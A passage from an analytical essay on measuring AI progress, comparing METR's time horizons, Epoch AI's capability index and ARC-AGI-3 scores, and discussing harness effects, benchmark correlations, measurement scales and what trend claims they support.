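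METR added the next model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart on 8 May 2026, the same day it posted the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The result therefore supports only the claim that the model's horizon is at least 16 hours. That is useful to an official who wants to know whether models have passed ten hours, but of little use for estimating the current pace, because models with horizons of 20 and 80 hours would look much the same despite being two doublings apart.

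METR can't fix this quickly, because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. Four attempts at a single 160-hour task would take 640 hours, a quarter of all the human time in the original study. Many of those attempts would probably fail, since only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded in the two collections with longer tasks. If someone gives up after three weeks, METR still has to pay for those weeks but gets no completion time.

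METR has therefore relied on estimates. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths across the whole suite come from an expert's judgement. Estimates are most common for tasks about as long as the time horizons of today's best models, so a systematic error in them would move recent horizons more than old ones and change the slope of the trend.

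Even the measured times are incomplete because they count only successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its times are probably too long because its contractors are new to each project. These two errors have opposite effects, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating each task's difficulty from AI results, then converting difficulty into human time using tasks that people have already done. This would be far cheaper than running new human trials, and it could extend the method to benchmarks that have no human times. But it would weaken the measure's main attraction, which is that it compares AI with a standard that doesn't depend on AI performance. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between human time and AI difficulty may change for longer tasks, where there would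 be no human times to check the conversion.

It is also unclear whether very long tasks exist in the sense METR requires. Each step must depend on the ones before, as in debugging a complex system where every fix reveals a new fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because separate people or AI runs could do them at the same time. Cotra argues that few projects stay this sequential for months. A team would split up a month of software work, and almost certainly a year of it. If managing the pieces is easy for AI, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, and further doublings of the time horizon would mean little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A METR colleague has suggested measuring how long a task would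 take a large team instead of one person.

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR used much longer tasks to try to raise the ceiling on the time horizons it could measure. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities in their title as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. They also fitted METR's own capability index, the MCI, so METR no longer relies on the horizon alone.

### Other tasks and other people

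METR's basic procedure works on any set of tasks with human completion times. Kwa and colleagues tried it on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with tasks from real open-source projects. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period.

The human times may explain much of the difference. The times on SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that they are especially low for easy tasks. Suppose the estimates are 10 minutes for an easy task and 4 hours for a hard one, while a contractor new to the code would need 1 hour and 5 hours. A model that advances from the easy task to the hard one gains 4.6 doublings by the estimates but only 2.3 by the contractor's times, so its doubling time is about half as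 long by the estimates.

The measured length of a task can depend heavily on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents performed as expected for tasks of the length the contractors' times implied, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A law that mentions "a ten-hour task" would therefore need to specify a newcomer's hours, as METR does.

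In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own test on video understanding, where the correlation between the two was low, and a 2026 study by Mertens and others that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A low correlation means a small β, which makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes in the success rate. With a β of 0.6, raising the success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks of a given length makes the horizon about a quarter longer, but with a β of 0.1 it makes the horizon four times as long. A very short doubling time in such a field may therefore reflect only a few more right answers. *BRIDGE* adds that METR's estimates for other domains depend on rules of thumb specific to each benchmark, which become more fragile as tasks become more varied and open-ended.

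Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, repeats the common complaint that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs, and credits METR with trying to correct this. Kwa and colleagues had tested whether messiness affects performance by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of it, such as novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. This supports METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing better than its estimates of how long they are. The evidence is limited because even the messiest task in the suite came with instructions and a scorer.

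METR's choice of testing software and models also affects the record. When it moved the original tasks to a new testing system, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. These shifts were well within the confidence intervals. METR also warns against treating its chart as a complete list of the most capable models. In August 2026 it still had no horizon estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so a jump between two points on the chart may span several releases that METR never measured.

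Many errors in the horizon estimates affect all models similarly, so they do little to distort the trend. If the two-hour tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis gives some support to this. Under their improved curve, several horizons in the 2-to-15-minute range fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. But they also estimated each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting it into time, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. They conclude that METR may have been measuring ability, and that the hours on its chart express that ability less exactly.

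## Individual benchmarks and the question of a single trend

A single benchmark doesn't require a statistical model or hundreds of hours spent timing people on tasks, which is why newspapers and company announcements mostly quote benchmark scores. But how fast a score rises depends on how hard the test is for current models.

### Steady progress on an S-shaped curve

The logistic function behind the ECI shows how large the distortion is. Suppose that capability improves at a constant pace, and that this pace multiplied by the benchmark's discrimination comes to r per month. A score of s then rises at

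ds/dt = r × s(1 − s)

With r at 0.46, an invented benchmark takes 20 months to go from 1% to 99%.

| Date | Score | Monthly rise at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1% | 0.5 points |
| Month 10 | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Month 20 | 99% | 0.5 points |

The pace of AI was the same in months 0, 10 and 20, but an analyst who extended the current rise as a straight line would make a very different forecast each time. In month 0, they would expect a score of 50% in nine years. In month 10, they would expect a perfect score within five months. In month 20, progress would seem to have almost stopped.

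The analyst can straighten the curve by converting each score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which here rise by 0.46 every month. The conversion works badly for scores near 0% or 100%. On a 100-question test, going from one right answer to two looks like six weeks of progress, while going from 50 to 51 looks like less than three days.

Benchmarks also differ in how long their scores take to rise. If the invented benchmark had twice the discrimination, its score would go from 1% to 99% in ten months, even with AI improving at the same rate.

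The ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzle benchmarks run by the ARC Prize Foundation, show how benchmarks can give conflicting impressions of progress. On 24 July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Progress would have seemed finished to someone following only the first test and very rapid to someone following only the third.

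### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The AI agent receives the grid and a list of legal actions, but no rules and no stated goal, so it has to work out both by playing. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median for people who completed that level. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the median. Most people would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

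The table tracks frontier scores on ARC Prize's unpublished games, using its standard setup. The first two scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the next two from ARC Prize, and the last from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Leading model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | −5.3 |
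| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 1.5 |

The largest gain on ARC-AGI-3 in percentage points was GPT-6 Astra's in September. The largest in log-odds was the rise to 7.8%, when the best model could still hardly play. The size of that rise in log-odds may be partly misleading, because scores below 1% depend on a few levels. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gave the best launch score as 0.37%, while another report gave 0.51%. The difference between those two scores in log-odds is a third as large as the whole gain from September to November.

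The floor also hid any progress made in the spring. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 0.25% at launch. Their successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Two months later, scores had begun to rise.

The ECI gives some idea of how much general progress lay behind the steepest part of the ARC-AGI-3 curve. From just before GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2, the ECI record rose by 11 points, about a fifth of its entire rise since GPT-4, while the ARC-AGI-3 frontier crossed half of its scale. Eleven points is about nine months of progress at the ECI's average pace, so the autumn was probably fast by that measure too. The ARC-AGI-3 chart alone could not have shown this, because it would have looked much the same in an ordinary autumn in which the leading models happened to reach the steep part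 of the curve.

The ARC-AGI-3 results therefore support the narrow claim that general-purpose models went from failing at unfamiliar games to playing them well within about six months. They do not measure the speed of AI progress in general. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

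### Gains from the model and gains from the setup

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 70.3% with another. The difference lies in the harness, the software that determines which tools a model has and what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

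An analyst has to change one thing at a time to separate the two kinds of gain. Faisal's November figures and those in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* allow this for two successive models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness and 0.1 points higher on the adapter, where there was no room left to improve. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter added 37 points for the older model and 30 for the newer one. A chart comparing GPT-6 Astra's standard score with GPT-6.2 Astra's adapter score would show a gain of 37 points in under three months, most of it from software that was already available in September.

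OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In log-odds, this gain is as large as the step from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra.

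The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a popular comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, because the first score came from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. Of the 92 points between them, the model accounts for 55 if it changes before the harness. If the harness changes first, it would account for roughly 25 points and the model for 67, judging by OpenAI's test on the public games. The split depends on the order because a given improvement adds more points in the middle of the curve than near either end. In both cases, the new model accounts for most of the gap, but well short of all of it.

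Zeng and colleagues went further and built a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the harness reached 99% on the public games by July, without any change to the models. This score somewhat overstates the system's performance, because they reran the games that went badly with a second model and kept the better result. Even so, models already on the market could do far more than the official chart implied.

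ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a like-for-like comparison, while OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings customers use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to every customer. A fixed setup is clearly better for measuring a trend, but it can become outdated. If developers increasingly train models to rely on retained reasoning, a harness that withholds it will understate the newest models most, and progress will look slower than it is. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, so an official can track each series separately over time.

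### Contamination and selective reporting

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so that the model can score well by recall. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the usual defence, which is to keep some tasks private and report record scores only on those. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, though the public games may simply be easier. Hiding the tasks does not stop a developer from training on thousands of similar ones. Contamination raises scores, and it also changes the measured rate of progress if newer models have seen more of the test than older ones.

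A developer can report results selectively without cheating. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% score in its opening summary. ARC Prize had run the model at six levels of reasoning effort on each harness, and scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard one. Using the adapter instead of the standard harness raised the top score by 37 points, far more than the gain from picking the best adapter run, which was at most about three points.

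### How closely benchmarks move together

A rising score on one benchmark would be better evidence of general AI progress if all benchmarks followed the same trend. Benchmarks do rank models in largely similar orders. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

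Some of this agreement is trivial. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test, so a sample that spans many years produces high correlations even if the skills tested are barely related. Epoch AI itself warns of this.

Another check is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variance between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The resulting sum accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. Human intelligence tests give a similar figure, typically 40% to 60%. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which probably made the data look more uniform than they are.

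The second component gave positive weights to benchmarks where an agent operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to video understanding, spatial puzzles and the hardest tier of a maths benchmark. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component was only just larger than one from random data would be, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. This kind of specialisation could distort a frontier chart. If the overall lead passes to a company that focuses on computer use, the frontier on computer-use benchmarks may jump even though AI in general has not sped up.

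Other studies disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests, which often lack the variety that this kind of analysis requires. The 2026 rebuild of the ECI with four abilities also counts against a single factor, though its data were sparse. The evidence as a whole favours one large common factor plus smaller real differences, but it doesn't settle how many there are.

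It also leaves open why the common factor exists. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a developer who raises it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

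In the deep world, policymakers could take a sudden acceleration in coding as a warning about law and biology as well, whereas in the contingent world it might mean only that companies had bought more training data for coding.

Specialised systems can be much better at one skill than at others. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, very small by current standards, scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch. The winning entry a year earlier had scored 24% on the private tasks. The small model's score is not evidence that it could draft a contract. The common factor describes the general-purpose models that companies currently choose to build, and it may not hold for other kinds of system.

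### One common factor and several speeds

Skills could improve at different speeds even if they shared a perfect common factor. In this invented example, one new model appears each year, and two skills are measured on interval scales.

| Year | Coding | Legal drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 6 |
| 4 | 60 | 8 |

The models rank in the same order on both skills, so the rank correlation is 1, and the ordinary correlation is 0.98. If an analyst first gives both sets of scores the same spread, as is common, a single component explains 99% of the variance. Yet coding improves five times as fast as legal drafting until year 2 and ten times as fast after that, because coding's rate of improvement doubles while legal drafting's stays constant.

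Correlations between benchmarks can miss differences in acceleration because they reflect whether scores rise together, whatever the size of the steps. A strong common factor is therefore good evidence that an index ranks models sensibly, but poor evidence that an acceleration in the index extends to every skill. For example, WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, has one of the larger weights in Epoch AI's first component, but its scores do not show the acceleration found in several other measures.

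The newest models are uneven in ways that benchmarks rarely capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. Yet the same model scored 100% on games in which it had to discover the goal for itself. A single trend line would hide this difference between two skills that sound alike.

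### What a single benchmark can tell an official

An official with a question about one task may learn more from a single benchmark than from any index. In MirrorCode, AI agents work for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the best model scored 56%. A software company can picture what that score means for its business, but could hardly do so with a five-point gain on the ECI.

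A new ability can also show up in one benchmark before it noticeably moves an index that averages more than 50. ARC Prize (2025) credits its first test with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Such a warning is useful when scores first rise above near zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 looked like a failure in July, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness in September. An official who waited for a respectable score would have lost most of the advance notice.

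Averaging benchmark scores can be dangerous when a regulator is concerned about a specific hazard, because a model that is mediocre overall may be very good at the one thing the regulator fears. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. This score shows that the model can do what the test requires, so a rule that depended on passing it would already apply. But the test can't show how far the model's abilities go beyond it, or whether the next model is more dangerous, so the regulator needs a harder test before the next release.

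## When two measures differ only in their units

The ECI frontier rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons, plotted in hours, form a steepening curve. The two charts still mostly agree, because the ECI rises by a roughly constant amount each time the horizon doubles.

### Converting points into doublings

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it noted that 5 points correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, a rise of r points a year implies a doubling every 60/r months. Epoch AI later fitted two lines to the ECI frontier, which rise by about 8 points a year up to April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then to December 2025. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the frontier for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rises by 14 points a year.

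| Rise in the ECI | Implied doubling time | METR's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 7.5 months | 6.8 months (models from 2019 to early 2025) |
| 15.5 points a year | 3.9 months | 3.6 months (since 2024, original tasks) |
| 14 points a year | 4.3 months | 4.3 months (since 2023, newer tasks) |

The match depends partly on which METR figure we use. On the newer tasks, METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is 2.9 months, much shorter than any doubling time the ECI implies.

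The check is also partly circular. Epoch AI got the 5 points by comparing its index with METR's horizons, so the average pace of the two was bound to agree over the years it used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives one such conversion:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Here C is a model's capability in the paper's units. The horizon doubles each time C rises by about 0.19 (ln 2 / 3.69), or about 4.5 points on the published index. The researchers tested the formula on models they had left out of the fit, but those models came from the same years as the models used in the fit, when almost every measure was rising. GPQA Diamond, a single exam of advanced science questions, accounted for 75% of the variation in horizons, compared with 85% for the whole index.

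Ties are a stricter test, because if two measures differ only in their units, models that tie on one must also tie on the other. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have about 146 points, yet METR gave them horizons of 39 and 122 minutes. The gap is 1.7 doublings, and the conversion predicts almost none. The confidence intervals (19 to 70 minutes and 56 to 254 minutes) barely overlap, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Units can explain why the two trends have different shapes, but not every difference between individual models.

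It is hard to tell whether the conversion still holds in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has 150 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has 155, so the horizon should have doubled. METR's estimates rose from 293 minutes to 719, or 1.3 doublings. This is consistent with the conversion, but the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate, 5 to 66 hours, is so wide that the comparison was very unlikely to show otherwise.

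Another set of tasks gives a similar exchange rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to the WeirdML benchmark and finds a horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 and about 38 hours for Opus 4.6. The two models are 33 ECI points apart, or 5.0 points per doubling of the horizon. WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in the ECI, so this evidence is not independent of the ECI. The WeirdML horizon for Opus 4.6 is three times METR's, so the exchange rate carries over to new tasks much better than the horizon itself does.

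METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so there is little data to check the conversion against beyond that point. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found that Anthropic's own version of the index tracked the logarithm of the 50% horizon with an R² above 0.99. The same analysis predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR then measured 3 hours 6 minutes, but *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR tested an early version of the model. The miss therefore neither refutes nor supports the conversion.

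Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 points, 19 more than Opus 4.6. Extrapolating from that gap at 5 points per doubling would put Fable 5.2's horizon at about 167 hours, a full working month. At 4.5 points per doubling it would be about 220 hours, and at 6 points about 110. If a rule took effect at a horizon of 160 hours, a small error in the exchange rate could change whether it was already in force.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

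Which chart shows the true shape of progress depends on what kind of scale each one uses, even if one measure can be converted perfectly into the other.

| Scale | What the numbers fix | Harmless changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Places in a race |
| Interval | Order and relative size of differences | y = mx + c, with m above 0 | Degrees Celsius |
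| Ratio | All of these and a true zero | y = mx, with m above 0 | Metres, hours |

A claim about measurements is meaningful if it stays true when the units change. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

Hours are a ratio scale, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task. But a model with a four-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon only if capability is proportional to hours.

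### Lewis's argument against both axes

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither chart shows amounts of capability. If one pupil gets six answers out of ten right and another gets four, the pupil with six is probably better at maths, but nobody would say they are 50% better. A loose link between score and ability is enough to rank people, but measuring amounts of ability requires a link almost as exact as a physical law.

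The ECI links capability to expected scores with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and that shape is an assumption. Under this curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 88% to 95%. If the curve were a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first step would take about three times as much as the second. The data can't determine which shape is right. Lewis notes that the Rosetta Stone paper tried both and that they fitted about equally well, with R² of 0.864 and 0.868. Epoch AI also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

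The objection to METR's scale is that the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder. A numerate adult can answer a times-table question in a second but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one from a doctoral maths exam. Psychologists often model completion times this way, assuming that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time by a constant. If each step doubles the human time, an AI that improves by one step every four months will have a horizon that doubles every four months. The curve would then be steep because people slow down so much on hard tasks, even though the AI improved at a constant pace. In METR's suite, solving an extra 6% of tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so the share of tasks solved rises much more gently than the horizon.

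Opus 4.6's horizon is 426 minutes longer than Opus 4.5's, which was 293 minutes. Lewis argues that if hours did measure amounts of capability, this upgrade, which took about ten weeks, would be a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same upgrade is about a fifth of the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Both figures depend on the scale, so neither gives the true size of the advance.

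### How well the argument holds

The argument against the ECI is strongest for small gaps. Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. Even replacing every score with the model's rank gives a similar chart, because scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. That similarity is not very reassuring, because ranks are a bad measure of progress. A company that releases one large upgrade adds one rank, but it could add a hundred by splitting the same upgrade into a hundred small releases.

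Epoch AI holds that, in theory, equal gains on the ECI should be equally impressive, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. The Rosetta Stone paper informally tested the first claim. By its estimate, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump seem less impressive, or that sparse data distorted the early scores. Either explanation may be right, but there is no outside standard for the size of the jumps that could show whether the index or the public's impression is wrong.

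The claim about human time is probably too simple, because Nguyen and Fithian found that, for short tasks, doublings of human time are not equal steps for AI either. This strengthens Lewis's conclusion, since even a logarithmic axis is then uneven. METR's scale still has its main advantage, an anchor outside AI testing, which Nguyen and Fithian call the chart's key idea.

The Opus example is weak as data, because the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval would put it barely ahead of Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR (2026) also reported correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons more than earlier ones, and the correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. But the reasoning doesn't depend on exact figures, since anything that doubles every six months gains as much in the latest six months as in all the time before.

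The example refutes the idea that capability is proportional to hours, but not the view that each doubling is one equal step. On that view, Opus 4.6 is 1.3 steps beyond Opus 4.5, out of nearly eight since GPT-4, which is a reasonable result. The doubling scale is unproven, but it is much more plausible than hours, and the ECI and the horizon nearly agree when progress is measured that way.

### Which claims survive

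If the measures are reliable only as rankings, a claim is safe only if it holds on every scale that gives the same ranking.

| Claim | Safe? |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is more capable than Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| The frontier reached 150 points in August 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek passed 150 points about a year later | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is twice as capable as Opus 4.5 | No |
| This year's gain was larger than last year's | No |
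| AI progress is speeding up | No |

Lags in months are especially useful because they don't depend on the units of the score. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 reached 150 points on 7 August 2025, and the first model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to pass 150 came out on 31 July 2026, almost 12 months later. Converting the scores into hours, or squaring them, would not change that lag. Measurement error could, because an earlier DeepSeek model scored 149.2 in April 2026, with an interval that includes 150, so the lag could be less than nine months.

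Some claims about size also remain valid. The advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 must be larger than the advance from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, because the first includes the second. The claim that the horizon now doubles every four months instead of seven can also be true about the length of tasks. It becomes doubtful only when someone restates it as a claim that capability is growing faster. Lewis separately suggests that a flaw common to both measures produced the apparent acceleration of 2024.

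Forecasts are less secure than records of the past because a forecaster has to decide on which scale the trend is a straight line. Suppose the horizon rises from 4 hours to 8 in six months. It will reach 16 hours in another twelve months if it keeps adding hours at the same rate, but in only six if it keeps doubling at the same rate. An official who needs a date for a rule can avoid arguing about amounts of capability, but still has to choose a curve and check it against later models.

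### Replies based on odds, temperature and money

One commenter on the essay agreed that the two charts show the same thing in different units, and added that linear progress on a chess-style rating amounts to exponential improvement. In the Bradley–Terry model behind such ratings, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The rating is the logarithm of strength, so when the rating rises at a constant rate, strength grows exponentially. "Twice as capable" could then mean having twice the odds of answering correctly.

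This produces a real ratio scale, but only for odds. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will choose Alice almost every time, so the odds of her being chosen will make her look many times better than Bob. The ECI has a further difficulty because its benchmarks differ in discrimination, or slope. One unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2, so the same gain in capability improves the odds by different amounts on different benchmarks.

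Lewis hopes that AI measurement might develop as thermometry did. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly until physicists had a theory of what temperature was. Another commenter replied that temperature is still not simple, since a change of one degree is far harder to achieve near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers manage anyway by choosing measurements that predict the outcomes they need and continually checking the predictions. This is a good reply for policy purposes, because officials can still use a measure with uneven spacing to predict that models will soon be able to do a particular kind of work.

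Lewis considers money the least bad measure. It is a ratio scale, and people already know why they care about wages and unemployment. Time horizons also have some economic meaning, because employers often pay for labour by the hour. But economic effects arrive late and depend on competition and habit as well as on what AI can do. Nor does a ratio scale make extrapolation safe. A commenter who thought revenue "a pretty nice number" noted that, if the trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

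### Stable rankings and an unstable rate

Putting a price on capability gives a concrete example of the spacing problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI fell between January 2025 and July 2026. It measured quality with a capability scale similar to the ECI, fitted to 4,605 scores for 782 models. Ten benchmarks linked the older models to the newer ones, but six of them behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because of contamination.

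Removing those six hardly changed the order of the models. Across 496 models, the rank correlation between the old and new scales was 0.998. The estimated fall in price changed much more, by an amount that depended on how Zhu treated errors in the capability estimates. The rates below are annual falls in the logarithm of the price.

| Treatment of errors | All ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference |
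|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring them | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Correcting for them | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Averaging over plausible scores (chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

A fall of 0.89 means prices drop by 59% a year, and a fall of 0.38 means they drop by 32%. Under the method Zhu chose in advance, the interval for the difference runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so the difference could be due to chance. The other two intervals exclude zero.

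The rate moved because the calculation uses distances between models. The study estimates how much more a model costs for each extra unit of capability, then multiplies that by the rise in average capability to see how much more buyers get for their money. With errors ignored, removing the six benchmarks cut the increase in log price per standard deviation of capability from 1.00 to 0.48. The rise in average capability barely changed, from 1.48 standard deviations to 1.55. The study therefore shows that a result that depends on distances between models can change a lot even when the rank correlation is near-perfect, but it doesn't show that the ECI's slope is wrong.

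The same thing could happen to a rate of progress. Imagine five models released a year apart, with index scores of 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150. Removing some suspect benchmarks changes the scores to 130, 138, 143, 146 and 148. The models stay in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two versions is 1. But the steady rise of 5 points a year becomes an average of 6.5 points a year in the first two years and 2.5 in the last two. An official would see constant progress on one version and a sharp slowdown on the other.

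Some published growth rates have held up when tested. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, METR's doubling time barely changed even when the time horizons changed a lot. METR's March correction had more potential to change the growth rate, because it lowered recent horizons more than old ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. That is small compared with the growth since GPT-4, but it is a quarter of the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

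The Rosetta Stone paper also found a stable rate after dropping benchmarks at random. Random removal is a weak test for a fault that several benchmarks share, because most of the faulty ones usually remain. Zhu's test, which removed six suspect links between old and new models, was much more demanding. Anyone who wants to base a rule on the slope of an index should ask for a similar test first.

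## Whether agreement between measures proves that progress sped up in 2024

The ECI and METR's time horizons both began to rise faster in 2024, but this doesn't prove that AI progress itself sped up. The two measures are built so differently that they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but they could make it for a shared reason, for instance if the tests in both changed in a similar way at about the same time.

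### Two bends of different sizes and dates

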